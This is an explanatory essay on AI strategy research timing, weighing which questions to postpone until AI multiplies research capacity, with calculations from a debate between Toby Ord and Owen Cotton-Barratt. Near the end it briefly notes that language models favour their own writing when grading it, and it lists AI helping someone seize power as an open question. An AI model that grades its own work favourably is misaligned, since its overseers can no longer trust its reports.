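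Encryption had other advantages that a neglected field may lack. Universities, technology companies and governments already employed many cryptographers, so the 2016 decision was about directing an established profession rather than finding a first researcher. Shor had specified the threat, and engineers could build and install the remedy before the machine existed. Unlike most technologies, quantum computers could also do harm before they arrived, because spies could collect encrypted messages decades ahead and decrypt them later. The time needed to prepare therefore included the years that messages had to stay secret as well as the years the switch would take.

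The probabilities can also differ widely. Snodin's estimate for advanced nanotechnology was 4–5% over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, while the experts on quantum computers gave at least 51–70% for a period of the same length. Nobody knows the date in either case, so an unknown date alone is not a reason to delay or to start. A funder considering nanotechnology would still have to show that preparation takes a long time, that someone can usefully begin it now, and that it is worth paying for at odds of about one in twenty.

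## AI strategy in 2026: which questions to leave for later

Researchers who study AI have some reason to expect their work to go a hundred times faster if they wait, because AI could eventually do much of it. A question that takes a year today might then take a few days. NIST had no reason to expect a similar speedup in cryptographers' work from waiting when it began replacing old encryption in 2016.

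AI strategy is the study of how the arrival of advanced AI might go and what governments, companies and others should do about it. Most of the work is thinking and writing, so researchers in the field could gain a lot by waiting. In February 2026 Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted *Which questions can’t we punt?* on the EA Forum. The essay recommends punting, or leaving for later, many questions that may ultimately matter most. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who had both written about the timing of AI research a decade earlier, debated it in the comments.

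### Counting the work that others will do

According to the essay, there are more open questions about AI strategy than researchers have time to answer, but AI tools and wider public interest should eventually make far more research possible. If nobody needs an answer to a question before then, a month of work on it today will add little to the research available when someone does. Researchers should therefore concentrate on decisions that people will have to make earlier.

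The essay defines this early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. Its "eyeballed guess" is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Counted from February 2026, that is about 2031, with a range of 2027 to 2041.

A field's importance and past neglect are therefore not enough to justify working on it. The usual case for a neglected field depends on how little work people have done so far, but a question that nobody studies in 2026 may have many people working on it by 2032. Counting the work people will do later favours questions that come up early, just as it favoured preparing for AI to arrive early in the first of Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models.

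A hundredfold rise in research capacity does not immediately multiply the total work done by a hundred. Suppose researchers study a question for five years at today's capacity, and capacity then rises a hundredfold. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra month of work today is inversely proportional to the total work done before the decision.

| Time from the jump to the decision | Total work, in months at today's capacity | Value of an extra month today, compared with no jump |
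|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% |
| 1 month | 160 | 38% |
| 2 months | 260 | 23% |
| 1 year | 1,260 | 5% |
| 5 years | 6,060 | 1% |

Present work loses about three-quarters of its value if the decision comes two months after the jump, but loses 99% only if the decision comes about five years after that. Capacity would probably also grow before and after the jump, so the value would fall sooner. The result also depends on the returns to research. If value grows as the square root of effort, a hundred times as much work cuts the value of an extra month to a tenth rather than a hundredth.

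### What the essay would postpone

*Which questions can't we punt?* argues that researchers should assume a question about the later stages of AI can wait unless they have a specific reason to work on it early. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The essay applies the rule within each area, so almost every area still has some questions worth studying now.

| Area | Leave for later | Worth studying now |
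|---|---|---|
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | What might happen in the medium term, and which concepts would help people think about it |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond when different systems report on their own states | When AI systems might matter morally, and which early decisions would be hard to undo |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for managing weaker systems |
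| AI safety | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like ours | Risks from earlier systems, and how to make them safe enough to trust with later problems |

The case for postponing is strongest for the question of how to divide up galaxies, because nobody can act on the answer until long after the early period, when people should have much better advice. The case is less secure for AI welfare, because it assumes that large numbers of AI systems with morally important interests won't exist very soon. If they did, this research couldn't be left for later, because companies would need to know how to respond to a system's reports of suffering.

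The essay makes several exceptions. One is research on timing itself, since nobody can safely postpone a question without some idea of when it will come up. Another is any early choice that would be hard to reverse, such as one that sets a lasting precedent. Researchers should also often do a brief first analysis of a question they plan to leave, to check whether it needs more work soon, as with the first look at atomically precise manufacturing.

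The essay also favours work on basic concepts, such as how to describe a system made of people and AI programs working together. AI might learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, developing better concepts now would make the later research more useful. Some of this work may also involve steps that must be done in order, which nobody can rush at the end.

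Much of the essay is a list of questions that people will need to answer soon. One is which checks on political power will fail once AI does a large part of the work in government and the economy. A country can't wait to find out, because by then the officials or institutions that restrained its leaders may no longer be able to. Others are whether AI could help someone seize power before superintelligence exists, and which uses of AI people should try to speed up or slow down.

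The essay suggests looking ahead only as far as a "foresight horizon", perhaps to the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. It casts doubt on imagining a good distant future and reasoning backwards to what we should do today, as some people would, because that reasoning has to pass through several periods in which the world and people's options would be very different.

### Ord's reply: a factor in the choice

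Ord accepted that the argument works if researchers know that a topic will receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the results, but he doubted that they could know this. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that much more work and a 50% chance of little or none. An extra month of research today keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by only about half.

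If *q* is the chance that the topic receives a hundred times as much work in time, then under logarithmic returns

share of value kept = (1 − *q*) + *q*/100

| Chance of a hundred times as much work in time | Share of value kept | How much better a late-stage project must be to compete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Equally good |
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 75% | 26% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
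| 99% | 2% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

The last column compares it with a project whose results people need before AI can help. The value of a person's work varies a lot between topics, so a researcher may easily have one idea that is twice as good as another. At 50%, then, she could reasonably choose the late-stage project. Ord concluded that timing should be an important factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule out any topic.

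His result seems to depend only a little on assuming either overwhelming help or none. If there are equal chances of no extra work, ten times as much work and a hundred times as much, present research keeps 37% of its value, and nine-tenths of that comes from the case with no extra work. Using the average of the three, 37 times as much work, would wrongly suggest that it keeps less than 3%.

The table also shows that disagreement about the chance of later help matters most when that chance is high. Raising it from 50% to 90% makes the required advantage about four or five times as large, and so does raising it from 90% to 99%. Two people who both say that help will "very probably" arrive could therefore make quite different choices.

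### Whether anyone can be more than 90% sure

Ord thought researchers could reach 90% confidence for some topics but not many, because help from AI might not arrive in time for several reasons. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. Decision-makers might need the analysis earlier than expected, because new ideas take time to spread. AI might also become very good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy and other conceptual work.

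Small doubts of this kind add up. If each of the three problems independently has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all of them is 86%. To be 90% confident of avoiding all three, a researcher would have to put the chance of each at about 3.5% or less. To be 99% confident, the figure would have to be about 0.33% or less.

Cotton-Barratt replied that higher confidence is sometimes reasonable. He argued that a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid technical progress, would bring enormous advances in many areas, and that some of the things people want to do will be far harder than others. By the time they can do the hardest ones, good analysis may have been easy to get for a while. Similarly, he said, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went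 to the moon.

That prediction would have been right, and governments used some of the extra capacity in time. They opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the first landing. But this is an easy case, because nobody could have built a moon rocket without first creating an industrial economy and training many scientists. It is less clear that AI must become good at strategy before it causes the problems that strategists study.

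Faster AI progress can also bring a decision forward. Without AI, a contest over resources in space might be 60 years away. AI that was good at designing rockets could bring it to within ten years, perhaps before any AI could give sound advice on how to manage it. So whether a question can wait depends less on the expected date than on which of these abilities comes first, and by how long.

Confidence above 90% seems reasonable for dividing up galaxies, since so much has to happen first. It seems too high for AI welfare, because companies already have to decide how to treat and describe their systems, and nobody knows when such decisions will start to matter morally.

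### Preparing for a future without the help

Cotton-Barratt also objected that Ord treated the chance of later help as a simple discount. If present work on a late-stage topic matters mainly in futures where that help doesn't come, researchers should ask what those futures are like and how much anyone can influence them. Cotton-Barratt thought those futures would generally be worse, but didn't know whether work done today would have more or less effect in them.

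With a 90% chance of help, the simple discount leaves about a tenth of the work's value. If an hour of work achieves three times as much as usual in the futures without help, the work keeps about 30% of its value. If an hour achieves only a third as much, because a secretive company makes all the decisions and ignores outsiders, the work keeps about 4%. Thinking about these futures could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

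It should also affect what researchers write. If officials have to act quickly without good AI advice, they won't have time to use a long theoretical treatment of space law, but they might use a short draft agreement with the main mistakes marked. Ord agreed that this was technically the right way to reason. He said it was fairly easy to apply once a project had started, by working as if no AI advice would arrive, but harder when choosing between projects.

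They also agreed that making the help more likely to arrive could be important. Suppose researchers have postponed 40 equally important questions, each with a 90% chance of a good answer in time. Raising that chance to 91% for all of them would add 0.4 good answers on average. Answering one of them now would add only about 0.1, because it would probably have been answered anyway. With these figures, improving the help is four times as valuable as answering a postponed question, if the two take the same effort.

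One commenter went further and asked whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, rather than concentrate on handing it over to AI successfully. But the same commenter pointed out that the two tasks overlap. Someone who has done good research on a question is better placed to automate that research and recognise a good answer, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do well.

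### What models could do by November 2026

How safely we can count on later help depends partly on how close AI already is to doing such research. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From one prompt, it worked out how to control a small keypad with no public instructions and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. But he still found important areas where it fell well behind people, and he said its weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors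 or hallucinations.

Weaknesses that are hard to describe are probably also hard to catch, which could limit how much research capacity grows. Suppose a strategy paper takes a person 100 hours to write, and checking a model's version takes her 20. She can then produce at most five times as many papers, however fast the model writes. To produce a hundred times as many, she would have to check each one in an hour or rely on models to do the checking. But language models often favour their own writing when they grade it, so they are not yet reliable judges. *Which questions can’t we punt?* lists among the early problems how to stop AI systems from burying researchers in "convincing-seeming slop".

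AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. No such test exists for a paper on how to prevent a coup, and people may not learn whether its advice was good until years later, if ever. This supports Ord's worry that conceptual research will lag behind engineering, though it doesn't show by how much.

Designing games and launching a business are not much like strategy research, and one model's results in 2026 are weak evidence of what models will do in 2031. Most forecasters have also recently underestimated AI. Still, questions that mainly require collecting and analysing information seem safer to postpone than questions that require new concepts or good judgement about what matters, because answers to the first kind are easier to check. That agrees with the essay's advice to work on concepts now. A commenter doubted this advice because conceptual work is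 the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. The objection is fair, because if people can't tell good conceptual work from bad, starting earlier may just produce more of both.

### Preparation that more research can't speed up

Another commenter warned against extending the essay's argument about research to other kinds of preparation. The main example was monitoring for dangerous diseases and building defences against them. Suppose a country needs one year to design a monitoring network and four years to build it. If AI cuts the design time to a week, the whole job still takes just over four years, so a country that postponed everything until AI could help would save less than a year and would be unprotected while it waited.

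Coalitions and treaties also take time, because people have to build trust and persuade their colleagues. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, says Ord wants governments to hedge against AI arriving early while also building institutions, movements and treaties that may need many years. Researchers can help by identifying which preparations take longest. The essay includes a question of this kind, which is whether countries should start building up some defences against later biological risks during the early period.

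People may also soon form habits and rules for treating AI systems, before the research is ready, and these could be much easier to influence at the start than to change later. For this reason, one commenter thought some work on AI welfare was worth doing now, while agreeing that the essay's examples of postponed questions could wait. The commenter favoured finding cheap measures that companies could adopt while the philosophical questions remain open. The essay also supports such provisional measures, so the disagreement is mainly about how much priority to give them.

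William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed what people can defer in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025. They consider a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, and people face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They accept that people could leave many of the resulting problems to later AI systems, but argue that this won't always work. Some problems will arise before those systems can help, and in other cases the opportunity to act will close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power or resources while none of them knows which will come out ahead.

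The 2026 essay agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse on the principle but starts from the opposite presumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress how many problems people can't simply delegate, including a race for resources in space and the treatment of digital beings. The essay assumes that most questions in those areas can wait, and that any exception needs a reason. Both sources would give the same advice about a question that clearly comes early or clearly comes late. The presumption matters for the many questions in between, where nobody has good evidence about timing.

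Leaving a question until later is also different from leaving it to AI. Rose Hadshar, in *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, worries about mistakes in both directions. She wants a principled way to decide which questions people should answer themselves and which ones AI can answer well. How to share the resources of space, for example, is partly a question of fairness. AI could describe the options and their consequences in 2035, but people may still want to make the choice, and they would need time to discuss it.

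### How much work postponed areas should get

Both sides want some work on the areas that the essay would mostly postpone. Ord calculated that if returns are logarithmic, as in Hanson's problem of dividing effort between scenarios, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much total work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. If 32 researchers were divided between three such topics, 20 would work on the one with no chance of becoming redundant, ten on the one with a 50% chance and two on the one with a 90% chance. If the last topic were five times as important as the others, the division would be 16, eight and eight.

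Ord thought this implied more late-stage work than the essay recommended, and it does imply more than a brief first analysis of each topic. But the answer is again sensitive to small changes in a high probability of redundancy. If the last topic's chance of redundancy is 99% instead of 90%, and the topics are equally important, its share falls from two researchers to about a fifth of one, which might mean one person checking on it for ten weeks a year.

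Cotton-Barratt didn't want everyone to follow the essay's approach. He said he wouldn't bet everything on help arriving in time, but he thought it was worth working out what that bet would involve and then putting part of the total effort into it. Ord accepted that timing could reduce a project's value tenfold. A funder could agree with both by giving most of the money to early questions and supporting a few people on late ones, though Ord would support more of those people than Cotton-Barratt would.

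Forethought itself has continued to work on space. In October 2026 it published an article by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space, and in November it released a podcast on American dominance in rocket launches. This work is compatible with the essay, which makes an exception for early events that are hard to reverse, as a lockout would be. If a lockout could happen within the next few years, some work on space governance would have to come before many of the questions on the essay's own list.
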